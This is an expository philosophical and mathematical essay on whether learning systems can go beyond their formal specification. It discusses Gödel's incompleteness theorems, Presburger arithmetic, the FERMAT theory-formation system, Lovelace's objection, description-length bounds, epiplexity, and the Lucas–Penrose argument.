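# Whether a learning system can produce new content beyond its formal specification

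## What a specification fixes, and what could count as going beyond it

A learning system is a program that changes its later behaviour in response to data, errors or rewards. Someone must first write a finite specification for it, which includes code, a vocabulary for representing the world, a set of hypotheses or axioms, an objective and a rule for making changes. People have long asked whether such a system can arrive at ideas, beliefs or goals that its specification did not already contain. In 1843 Ada Lovelace denied that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could originate anything, and in the 1930s logicians worked out with some precision what a system of axioms can and cannot prove. Three answers have found lasting support. Some hold that a program only works out the consequences of what people put into it, others that a system can go beyond its axioms only by risking contradiction,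 and others that following rules can itself produce something new.

Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. "New", "contain" and "specification" each have several meanings, and an argument that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

### The parts of a specification

A learning system's specification is everything that fixes the system before it runs. For example, a program might learn to predict tomorrow's temperature from today's. Its vocabulary is the set of quantities it can represent, here the two temperatures. Its hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it can choose from, which might contain every straight-line relation between the two. Its objective might be to keep the average squared error small, and its update rule shifts the line a little after each error. The weather records are not part of the specification because they arrive later.

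A formal system plays the same role for a system that reasons from axioms as the straight lines do for the weather program. It consists of a vocabulary, a set of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that some algorithm must be able to decide whether any given statement is an axiom and whether any given step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore check any finished proof, but it cannot always determine in advance whether a proof exists. A set is computable if some program that always halts decides what belongs to it, and computably enumerable if some program can list its members, perhaps without end. The theorems of a formal system are always computably enumerable, because a program can go through every possible proof in order and print the last line of each valid one. Once the system includes enough arithmetic,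 its theorems are no longer computable, so no general method can determine whether a sentence that has not yet appeared on the list ever will.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, a result called explosion. Suppose a system proves both P and not-P. From P it can infer "P or Q" for any sentence Q, and from "P or Q" and not-P it can infer Q. A system is complete if, for every sentence in its vocabulary, it proves either the sentence or its negation. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, because it proves both.

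Expressing something is different from proving it. A set of numbers is definable in a vocabulary if some formula in that vocabulary is true of exactly those numbers. For example, addition is enough to define the even numbers, as those x for which some y satisfies y + y = x. The expressive power of a vocabulary is the range of things it can define. A conservative extension of a theory is an enlarged theory that proves nothing new in the old vocabulary, though it may prove a great deal using its new terms.

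### Gödel's two theorems

Any consistent formal system that can carry out a small amount of elementary arithmetic has a statement in its own language that it neither proves nor refutes. This is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936. Gödel's second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Seven axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, together called Robinson arithmetic, are enough for the first theorem. The usual proofs of the second need somewhat more.

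Unprovability in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is always relative to one formal system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Some other system proves the missing sentence trivially, by taking it as an axiom, so the theorem does not identify truths that nobody can prove, although it is commonly misread that way. Adding the axiom still leaves the system incomplete if it is consistent, because the extended system is also a formal system that includes arithmetic and so has an unprovable sentence of its own. The same is true of every later system extended in this way.

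Gödel's method also constructs the missing sentence mechanically from a specification of the system. A program could thus take a description of its own axioms, compute a sentence that those axioms do not prove (provided they are consistent), and add it to them. This can be described as the system going beyond its axioms or as one more output of a procedure that somebody wrote, and neither description involves a logical mistake.

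### Five things that "beyond the specification" can mean

In the weakest sense, a system goes beyond its specification when it produces an output that the designer did not foresee. Turing (1950) described a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Yet a patient person with the code could work out each answer by hand. Whether an output is unforeseen therefore depends on what people have worked out as much as on the machine, and even a small program can produce one.

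A second possibility is a theorem that the original axioms do not prove. Whether a theorem meets this test does not depend on people, since a proof from those axioms either exists or does not. For example, if a program starts from a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic and adds the statement that they are consistent, it gains a theorem that it can state in its original vocabulary.

The system might instead acquire a concept that its original vocabulary cannot define. Proving more theorems in that vocabulary will not provide the concept, because no formula in it picks out exactly the things the concept applies to. One example is multiplication for a system that has only addition, which is simple enough to work through in full. Another is the truth predicate, which would pick out exactly the true sentences of a language.

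For learners that fit data, the question is usually whether they can reach a hypothesis outside the class they started with. If the real relation between two temperatures is a curve, the weather program above will settle on the straight line that fits best, and more data will only make its estimate of that line more precise. To do better, it would have to start fitting curves, and whether it can depends on how its programmer wrote the update rule.

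The last candidate is a final goal, something a system pursues for its own sake, which does not follow from the system's original goals. Most of the new goals people observe do follow from the original ones. A delivery robot that starts keeping its battery charged has a new goal in the ordinary sense, but that goal follows from its goal of delivering parcels, and the robot would drop it if it could deliver parcels without a battery.

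These five need not occur together. A system may prove something new without gaining a new concept, as with the consistency statement, or it may gain a concept and still prove nothing new in its old vocabulary.

### Arithmetic with addition only

Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but not multiplication. It is named after the logician Mojżesz Presburger, who studied it in 1929. It can express multiplication by any fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x, but not the product of two variables.

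The reason lies in which sets the theory can define. Ginsburg and Spanier described these sets in a theorem that number theorists still use, for instance in *Rank-two recurrence results for polynomials and questions of dynamical Mordell--Lang type* (2026). *Synchronized CTL over One-Counter Automata* (2023) states the result for sets of single numbers, where the definable sets are the finite unions of arithmetic progressions, with a lone number counting as a progression with step zero. This follows from quantifier elimination. If one adds symbols for order and for remainders, every formula of the theory reduces to one without "for all" or "there is". A formula about a single number x then becomes a combination of conditions such as "x is less than 7" and "x leaves remainder 2 on division by 5". Once x is larger than every constant in the formula, conditions of the first kind no longer change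 as x grows, and only the remainders matter. Because remainders repeat, every definable set is periodic from some point on.

Every set of natural numbers definable from addition alone is eventually periodic, but the set of perfect squares is not. Suppose that beyond some threshold the pattern of squares and non-squares repeated every p numbers. Choose a square k² past the threshold, with k large enough that 2k + 1 exceeds p. The next square is k² + 2k + 1, so k² + p lies between two consecutive squares and is not a square, although the repetition requires it to be one. If a formula with addition alone defined multiplication, the squares would be definable too, as those x for which some y satisfies y · y = x. So there is no such formula. *Multi-Dimensional Interpretations of Presburger Arithmetic in Itself* (2020) reaches the same conclusion using functions. The functions definable from addition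 are exactly the piecewise linear ones, and squaring is not piecewise linear.

Suppose a program that reasons in Presburger arithmetic adds a symbol for multiplication, together with its two recursion equations:

x · 0 = 0

x · (y + 1) = (x · y) + x

The equations determine the product of any two numbers step by step. The program now has a concept, multiplication, that no formula in its old vocabulary could express.

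The enlarged theory proves nothing about addition that Presburger arithmetic could not already prove, because Presburger arithmetic is complete. If the enlarged theory proves a sentence A about addition alone, Presburger arithmetic must prove either A or its negation. If it proved the negation, the enlarged theory, which keeps all the old axioms, would prove both and be inconsistent. But the enlarged theory is consistent, since the ordinary numbers satisfy all of its axioms, so Presburger arithmetic already proves A. The same reasoning applies to any consistent addition to any complete theory, so every such addition is a conservative extension.

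The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions distinguishes conservativeness from eliminability, the requirement that every formula with the new term have a provable equivalent without it. Multiplication added to Presburger arithmetic is conservative but not eliminable, so the new symbol is more than an abbreviation. In Peano arithmetic, the standard theory with both addition and multiplication, one can introduce exponentiation by the same kind of recursion equations, but it meets both requirements because a formula in the old vocabulary already defines it. Even then, the entry allows that the definition may add a conceptual resource, though no new truth-condition. The same kind of definition can thus add expressive power to one theory but not to another.

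The program's enlarged theory includes the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, so it is subject to Gödel's first theorem, which did not apply to the old theory. Although every statement in the old theory's language could be proved or disproved, the new theory leaves some statements in its language undecided, and no machine-checkable list of further axioms can settle them all without contradiction. But the new theory can represent far more sets, and most of that gain came from adding one symbol and two equations. In any consistent formal system with Robinson's axioms, every computable set has a formula with which the system can prove that each member belongs and each non-member does not. The theory can now represent the primes, the powers of two and every other computable set in this way. Stronger axioms, up to those of set theory, do not extend this range of sets.

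### The current theory and the whole program

Somebody specified the program that added the symbol, giving it the ability to introduce symbols and perhaps the form of the equations. Did the program go beyond that specification by adding the symbol?

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this type. It presents FERMAT, an environment in which a program invents definitions and conjectures and passes the conjectures to an automatic prover. In one configuration, the program starts with only zero, the successor function and equality, and develops addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Zero and successor are both definable from addition, so the starting vocabulary can express no more than Presburger arithmetic can. By the argument about squares, Presburger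 arithmetic cannot define multiplication.

FERMAT defines multiplication with "Map Iterate", one of its nine rules for producing definitions. The rule turns a function into a new one by applying it repeatedly. Applied to successor, it gives addition. For a function F of two arguments and a starting value v, it produces a function G with G(x, 0) = v and G(x, n + 1) = F(G(x, n), x). With addition as F and zero as v, this gives the pair of equations above. The rule mentions no particular function, but Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote the pattern into it in advance, and the notation in which FERMAT stores its definitions already allows arithmetic expressions, including products. FERMAT therefore acquired a concept that it could not have defined from its three starting items alone, but it did so by filling in a template that its code already contained.

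Its goals have the same two layers. The system gets an outer reward for reaching any of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. It learns an inner reward, which scores how interesting each new item looks. A language model writes candidate scoring programs, and the system keeps those that lead to more outer reward. From the three starting items, runs guided by the best evolved scores reached about ten of the 180 on average, compared with fewer than five for random choices. The inner goal is new and nobody wrote it by hand, but the system keeps it only because it serves the outer one, so it is not a new final goal. The outer reward also could not credit a concept that was missing from the textbook list. The experiment is evidence of rediscovery, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe inventing new production rules as an open problem.

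Turing considered how a learning machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and he thought the puzzle could be resolved. He granted that the complete rules are "time-invariant", but said that the rules that change in learning are more modest ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States, presumably with the ordinary laws made under it in mind. In these terms, the current theory is the set of axioms, concepts, hypotheses and goals the system is working with at a given moment, and the whole program is the rule by which it moves from one such state to the next. A revision that goes outside the current theory is still a step that the program permits.

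This does not show that the whole program is always the right standard, but it does have one consequence for a program that runs without input. If such a program prints every sentence it comes to accept and never withdraws one, the complete list is computably enumerable, however often the program changes its axioms. If the list is also consistent and includes Robinson's axioms, Gödel's theorem applies to it as it does to each stage, so some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from the list.

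Most learners do take input, which may or may not count as part of the specification. If it does not, a good deal of content comes from outside the program. Two copies of the weather program, one running in Oslo and one in Cairo, will end with different lines, and the code they share cannot account for the difference. Turing drew a similar division when he separated a mind's initial state from its education and other experience. If the input does count, the specification of a deterministic machine settles every output, and the machine can go beyond it only in the weak sense that nobody foresaw the result. But the same is true of any deterministic process, including a human brain if brains are deterministic, so this is no reason to think less of machines. Turing also thought it wise to build a random element into a learning machine, which makes the machine nondeterministic but adds little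 that anyone would call a concept or a reason.

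## The view that a program only unfolds what was put into it

People who hold this view accept that a program can print things nobody expected and can even rewrite its own code. But they maintain that whoever wrote the program and supplied its input had already determined all of this, much as the axioms of geometry determine its theorems. Their arguments draw on the design of the first computers, information theory, the idea of a rule, and the contrast with living things. These arguments rule out different kinds of novelty, and none rules out all five.

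### Lovelace's claim and Turing's replies

The best-known statement of the view comes from Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*, which she published in 1843 with her English translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote the notes in close collaboration with Babbage. The engine, which he never completed, was to take its instructions from punched cards. Her last note opens with a warning against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

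Lovelace allowed that the engine's output could be varied and unexpected. Elsewhere in the notes she observed that a few basic relations have endlessly varied consequences if one carries the deductions far enough. She thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in its symbols. She also suggested that one could invent arbitrary laws for a series and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

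Ada Lovelace's program for the Analytical Engine computes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many mathematical formulas. The engine calculates each number from the earlier ones, using a formula that a mathematician derived, and feeds the result back in as data for the next round. It could go on without end and print numbers that nobody had seen, but it would still be using the formula on its punched cards.

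Lovelace allowed that the engine could produce outputs nobody foresaw. She denied that it could succeed in "anticipating any analytical relations or truths", so in her view it could not produce theorems or concepts unless a person had supplied the method. This is a fair description of the Analytical Engine, since her notes describe only fixed calculations for it. Whether it is true of all programs depends on what "know how to order" means.

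Turing gave two replies. The first was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He thought it a fallacy to assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. The second was the "child machine", a fairly simple program that people would educate with rewards, punishments and instruction. Its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. Readers commonly take Turing's learning machines as his answer to the objection from Gödel's theorem, but *Turing’s Responses to Two Objections* argues that they make more sense as an answer to Lovelace.

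The child machine is the better reply, because a person can know how to write a program that learns without knowing how to write what it will learn. Defenders of the view can respond that the content then came from the teacher or the data. That is often true, but Lovelace made a different claim. Nobody who set up the weather program in Oslo knew which line it would settle on, so nobody knew how to order it to use that line.

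### Whether surprise shows more than ignorance

*Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) rejected the reply that computers can surprise people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the paper held that computers surprise people because people are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware fails, and that the computer originates nothing in either case. A blog post, *The Lovelace Test Responds*, quotes the example of a factory robot that mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a bumper. Even if designers saw the result as the first step towards a new type of car, nobody would credit the robot with inventing it.

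Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which they named after Lovelace. As Gajewska (2025) restates it in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, a system passes if it produces an output by processes it could repeat and its designer cannot explain how it did so. The repeatability requirement excludes the robot's accident.

The test requires that a program's designer cannot explain its output, but "cannot" is ambiguous. If it means that the designer has not managed to explain the output, any program too complicated for its designer to follow will pass, and the test measures the designer's ignorance, which was the complaint against Turing. If it means that no amount of time and skill would produce an explanation, no deterministic program can pass, because a complete record of its steps accounts for every output. The test then restates the view that a program only unfolds what was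 put into it, without giving a reason for it. Whether large neural networks pass depends on what counts as an explanation, since their designers can reproduce every multiplication but often cannot say in useful terms why the network gave a particular answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Bringsjord and colleagues that people originate something in almost every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the occasion. It leaves open whether computers can do the same. Language models now routinely produce such sentences. A defender of the unfolding view would probably reject this standard of originality, arguing that a new and fitting sentence may still follow from the program and its training text.

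Some later tests do not consider the designer. Gajewska asked 46 people with a background in cognitive or computer science to distinguish DALL-E 2 images from human artists' work, and under some conditions they did no better than chance. This could happen whether the system had originated its images or closely imitated its training data, so the result does not help decide whether a program only unfolds what was put into it.

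Surprise can still carry information about the output, as well as about what the observer doesn't know. In *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, Ren (2026) used a small network as the observer. The network had learned to reconstruct handwritten digits. It took a few learning steps on each new image, and Ren compared its error before and after. Korean characters could start with about the same error as digits blended with noise, but the learning steps reduced the error much more for the characters. Both were unfamiliar, but only the characters had structure that the network could learn quickly. Ren says that such surprise is still relative to the observer, because the same image may be familiar to one observer and unlearnable for another.

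### The description-length bound

Information theory allows a more exact version of the view, one that does not depend on what anybody happens to know. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. If a program p with input d prints x, then

K(x) ≤ |p| + |d| + c

where |p| and |d| are the lengths of the program and its input, and c is a constant that does not depend on either. To prove this, write p and d one after the other, in a code that lets the machine tell where each ends, and put in front of them a fixed instruction to run the first on the second. The whole is a program that prints x, so the shortest program that prints x cannot be longer. The constant is the length of the fixed instruction.

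For example, a program of about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits at eight bits per character, can print the digits of π for as long as it runs. Making it stop after a million digits takes a few dozen more bits. Written out, the million digits take about 3.3 million bits and look patternless, yet their shortest description is at most about 1,650 bits. Such compression is rare, since fewer than one in a thousand binary strings of a given length have a description even ten bits shorter than themselves.

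Running a program for longer adds very little information. The state of an input-free program after a trillion steps can be described with just the program and the number of steps, which takes about fifty bits to specify. Similarly, in Claude Shannon's information theory, applying a deterministic function to a random variable can never raise its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record its value.

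The bound is a theorem, so the dispute is over what it implies. A program of a few lines can print every finite string in order of length, and it will eventually print every proof, scientific hypothesis and novel. The entire list has a very short description, but most strings on it do not, because specifying a string's position on the list usually takes about as many bits as the string itself. The program therefore "contains" every possible idea, but not in a useful sense. The bound excludes a program that, without input, singles out one item whose shortest description is much longer than the program.

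A related theorem of Gregory Chaitin's limits what anyone can prove about complexity. Suppose a formal system whose theorems are all true could prove, for some large number L, that a particular string has complexity greater than L. A program could then search the system's proofs until it found such a proof and print the string. The program would need only a description of the system and the number L, which take few bits to write down. For large enough L, the program would be shorter than L bits, contradicting the proof that the string has no description that short. Each such system therefore has a limit above which it cannot prove the complexity of any string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at often no more than a few thousand bits. A program that reasons from fixed axioms therefore can never prove that any output, including its own, is more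 complex than that.

None of this rules out any of the five kinds of novelty, as long as one compares a system's later state with its earlier one. The millionth digit of π may be unforeseen. Adding a consistency statement to a set of axioms, or multiplication to a theory of addition, takes a small fixed number of bits. Description length measures how much one must write down, not what a theory can prove or express. When a learner takes in data, the bound also rises by the length of the data, which for many learners is far greater than the length of the program.

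### Structure that is new to an observer with limited computation

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, but the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. According to the description-length bound, the network contains hardly anything beyond the rules, the algorithm and any random numbers used in training. Yet a person who has only the rules cannot play like AlphaZero. Finzi and colleagues regard the bound's result as a fault in the measure, which does not count the computation needed to produce the network.

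They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, for an observer who can afford only T steps of computation. The observer may use any program P that, within T steps, can both calculate the probability of any possible data and generate samples with those probabilities. For random data X, the best such program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, and the value of the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy of X. Roughly, epiplexity is the amount of structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that remains unpredictable to the observer. A series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity,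 while 010101... has little of either.

A deterministic computation can create information for an observer limited in this way. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient (polynomial-time) test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. The output's ordinary entropy is only k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to n for any observer limited to polynomial-time computation. But the added bits do not help a learner, because the epiplexity stays close to constant.

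One test for structure used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change together in steps. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a rule is a table with eight entries. Language models were given a starting row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces simple repeating behaviour, and the models soon predicted it perfectly while learning little. With rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they improved slowly as computation increased, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

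Rule 54 generates patterns that travel along the row and collide. In a further experiment, one kind of model predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the rows in between. With little computation, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity at first rose as computation increased, probably because the models were learning more kinds of moving pattern. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models did better and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they had found the rule and were simply applying it. A defender of the unfolding view would expect this, since an observer with enough computation needs only the rule. An observer with too little computation to apply the rule has to learn something longer than the rule to predict at all well.

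Learners can also acquire a method that the source of their data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol determines the probabilities of the next, and gave the models a table of those probabilities with part of it missing. Generating a sequence requires only looking up probabilities in the complete table. To predict a sequence, the models had to use the part of the table they could see and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

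An experiment with chess gave some evidence that learned structure is reusable. The researchers trained models on game records with the final position placed either before or after the moves, a choice that doesn't affect the older measures of information. Putting the position first gave higher estimated epiplexity. After further training, the models trained this way were more accurate at judging which side was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles.

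The proofs establish less than the experiments suggest. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the rate they guarantee is only logarithmic in the data's length. They think it likely, but have not proved, that an output's epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that made it by any amount. Their experimental figures are estimates from neural networks, and the method that needs less computation usually gives values several times larger than their other method.

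Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. A program that revises itself may well have its own code, so the novelty would remain only where the program lacks the compute to run or analyse that code, as with rule 54 on a small compute budget.

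Epiplexity thus makes the weakest kind of novelty, the unforeseen output, more substantial. The output can be new to the system that computed it, as AlphaZero's games were to AlphaZero, and can leave that system with a model it can reuse. The experiments do not show a learner gaining a concept that its vocabulary could not define. A moving pattern in rule 54 is an arrangement of cells and can be described in those terms. The models also stayed within their hypothesis class, since their networks could already represent every function they learned.

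### Rules for changing rules

A program that rewrites its own rules is not an obvious exception to the view, because Lovelace had already considered machines that change their procedure. Her list of the engine's powers includes changing its processes "on the occurrence of any specified contingency". In the Bernoulli program, the programmer has specified a test for whether a result is zero and what the engine does in each case. Depending on the answer, the engine either continues with the present number, or stops or starts on the next one.

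The regress argument extends this to every program. Suppose the weather program has a rule to add a squared term, and so begin fitting curves, after a hundred bad forecasts. If it later reduces the hundred to fifty, another rule governs that change. Because the program is finite, the series must end in a rule that the program neither wrote nor changes. Everything the program becomes follows from that rule, the starting state and the input. George Kampis made a similar point in *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* (1991), writing that even robots that assemble other robots, or themselves, have software that is "ready-made and completely defined from the beginning on". Ben Goertzel quotes the passage in *Self-Generating Systems* (1994), a chapter of his book *Chaotic Logic*.

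The conclusion is correct, but the last rule may contribute almost all or almost none of the content of a learner's current rules. An ordinary processor has a fixed set of instructions that no software alters, and it will run any program that fits in its memory. Someone who knew only the instruction set could not tell what the computer was doing. When a learner's last rule is as permissive as this, the content of its current rules comes almost entirely from its starting program and its input. FERMAT is close to the other extreme because it has a ready-made template for multiplication.

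People also work under constraints they did not choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a program's limits with those set by biology and genetic inheritance, and doubts that the two would have to differ in kind if the program were complex and fast enough. Someone who changes her mind about how to weigh evidence still relies on some way of judging that she did not invent. The regress argument rules out any system, human or machine, that is the author of all its own rules. It does not rule out unforeseen outputs, or theorems, concepts and hypotheses that are new to the system. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that rule-following can itself produce something new.

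The argument is stronger when applied to new final goals. When the last rule accepts a change only if it serves a fixed objective, every goal the system adopts will serve that objective, as FERMAT's measure of interest served its outer reward. Not every program has such a rule, and one that occasionally overwrote its objective at random would acquire new final goals, but it would have no reason for them.

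### The contrast with living systems

Kampis thought that organisms and minds, which he called component-systems, escape the regress because nothing in them corresponds to a complete program. *Self-Generating Systems* quotes the definition of a component-system as having a finite set of permanent building blocks that can form an open-ended variety of components. The system's own processes build these components and take them apart, and every permissible component can actually occur. Kampis compared the blocks to LEGO, but with structures that can act on one another and build new ones. His main biological example was a soup of organic molecules.

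His "Main Theorem" is that nobody can know the names of the components, or what the names mean, before the system produces them. He concluded that the behaviour of a component-system is "fully uncomputable and unpredictable". If he was right, organisms can acquire concepts that no earlier vocabulary covers, and no program can imitate this ability.

Goertzel disputes the step to uncomputability. In his reconstruction, the proof works only if one assumes that the set of permissible components is itself uncomputable. A program could not then produce exactly that set, but only because its uncomputability was assumed from the start. The assumption is false for LEGO, which has finitely many types of brick, so a program can go through all the finite structures in order of size and eventually produce each one. Goertzel also complains that Kampis never defines component-systems adequately. Kampis's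 justification was that they would need functions that act on themselves, which ordinary mathematics does not allow, though he conceded later in the book that some versions of set theory do. Programs routinely do something similar, since a program can take its own text as input.

Goertzel's alternative is a robot that rebuilds itself and makes small random errors. The errors accumulate, any structure has some chance of appearing, and no deterministic program can predict the outcome. Goertzel considers this enough for creativity, which he describes as an interplay of rules and randomness. But a machine that prints the results of endless fair coin tosses will also, with probability one, print a sequence that no program can compute, without forming any new concept. So even if Kampis's theorem were sound, uncomputability alone would not explain what is special about organisms.

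In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a more recent argument that does not require a theorem of this kind. It is based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver, for example, can drive screws, open paint tins, wedge doors and scratch backs, and nobody could list all its uses beforehand. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman conclude that algorithms cannot deal with affordances, that only organisms can exploit new ones, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore out of reach for the present algorithmic approach.

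The premise is plausible, but the conclusion needs more support. A program does not need a complete list of uses to find one that was missing from its starting list. A robot that pokes, levers and strikes things with whatever is at hand, and records what happens, may discover that a screwdriver opens a tin. It learns this from the world through its input, as a person would, and people cannot list the uses of a screwdriver in advance either. The argument would apply to a robot if the robot's vocabulary could not describe the new use. To set organisms apart, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would then have to show that organisms can learn concepts they could not previously express, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied even of human beings.

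## The view that a system which steps outside its axioms must risk contradiction

A program can add axioms to its theory, but the old axioms may not guarantee that the enlarged theory is consistent. Some philosophers have concluded that a machine, unlike a person, must either stay consistent and miss truths that a person can see, or reach those truths and become inconsistent. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the Oxford philosopher John Lucas. He argued against mechanism, the claim that some machine could be a complete model of a human mind, but he also discussed at length what happens when a machine changes its own axioms.

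### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, started from the premise that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of operation types and initial assumptions. Someone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Any run of the machine would then correspond to a proof, and whatever the machine produced as true would be a theorem. Lucas allowed the machine to choose at random between operations, provided no option could lead to inconsistency.

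Lucas's next premise was Gödel's first theorem. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence it cannot prove, which amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in this system". Lucas claimed that any rational person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, because the system does not prove it. He concluded that the person can do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

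Turing had already replied to arguments of this type that each defeats only one machine, and that nobody could defeat all machines at once. Lucas answered that he did not need to. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas then looks for a sentence it cannot produce. If the mechanist changes the machine, Lucas may look again. In Lucas's view, mechanism fails if every machine anyone specifies loses, even if a different sentence defeats each one.

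### Machines that change their own axioms

One response is to give the machine the sentence it lacks, but Lucas replied that this creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. A designer could automate an endless series of such additions with what Lucas called a "Goedelizing operator". But a finite rule still specifies the whole series, so the machine with the operator is also a formal system, and a person can construct a sentence that it will never add.

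The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt unproved statements as guesses, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence, which is false but need not lead to a contradiction. If the machine guessed at random, he thought, it would be a poor imitation of intelligence, and if it guessed by rule, Gödel's method would apply again. In a footnote, he based this last step on a result about computably enumerable sets of added sentences. That result is not enough, because the sentences that the machine adopts and never drops may not form such a set. No program can always tell which guesses will survive. Logicians have studied such machines under the name "dialectical systems".

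Lucas also considered a machine that was inconsistent from the start. Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are such machines. Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent machine, but the machine could prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lucas thought people were different, because they contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the statements when they notice. He then imagined a rule to hide the contradictions. Whenever the machine had proved both a sentence and its negation, it could reject the longer proof, or the axiom that came last in a fixed order. Lucas called this irrational, because the machine would use an axiom on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid contradiction, whereas a mind would abandon the faulty axiom altogether.

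The complaint is fair against the rule about longer proofs. It is weaker against an ordering of axioms, if the order reflects how well supported each axiom is and the machine permanently drops any axiom it rejects. Lucas would have described that machine as fallible but self-correcting. He held that Gödel's theorem still applies to it, which again depends on whether its final beliefs are computably enumerable.

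Turing had also suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have ideas of its own, much as a nuclear pile behaves differently above a critical size. Lucas accepted that this might happen. But if nobody could work out the system's behaviour from its parts, and it answered Gödel's question correctly, he would no longer count it as a machine "within the meaning of the act". Its builders would have created a mind out of valves and relays. Lucas therefore conceded that people might build a system that no formal system describes, and denied only that it would be a machine.

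On Lucas's account, then, a machine that changes its axioms becomes another consistent formal system with its own unprovable truth, becomes inconsistent, or stops being a machine. The first outcome is a failure only by the standard he chose, a person who always stays one step ahead of the machine. The machine can now prove a theorem that it could not prove from its old axioms, and it can do the same again.

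### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reformulated it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that the argument, if it succeeded, would refute the widely held theory that the human mind is a computer.

In the later version of Penrose's argument, a mathematician supposes that some formal system F captures everything she could ever establish about arithmetic. She trusts her own methods, so she believes that everything F proves is true. She adds to F the supposition that she is F, and believes that the enlarged system is also free of error. She can therefore see that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. Yet the system cannot prove that sentence, although it was supposed to capture everything she could conclude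 on that supposition. Penrose inferred that no such F exists, and looked for an explanation in undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the mathematician's certainty about her own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not she assumes she is a machine, for reasons related to Löb's theorem. If he is right, she should give up that certainty, and Penrose's argument does not settle whether she is a machine.

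### Who knows that the system is consistent

Putnam published a simpler objection in 1960. For a complicated machine, a person can usually prove only that if the machine's system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine that can do enough arithmetic can prove the same conditional about itself. To assert the sentence outright, the person must know that the system is consistent, which Gödel's theorem does not establish.

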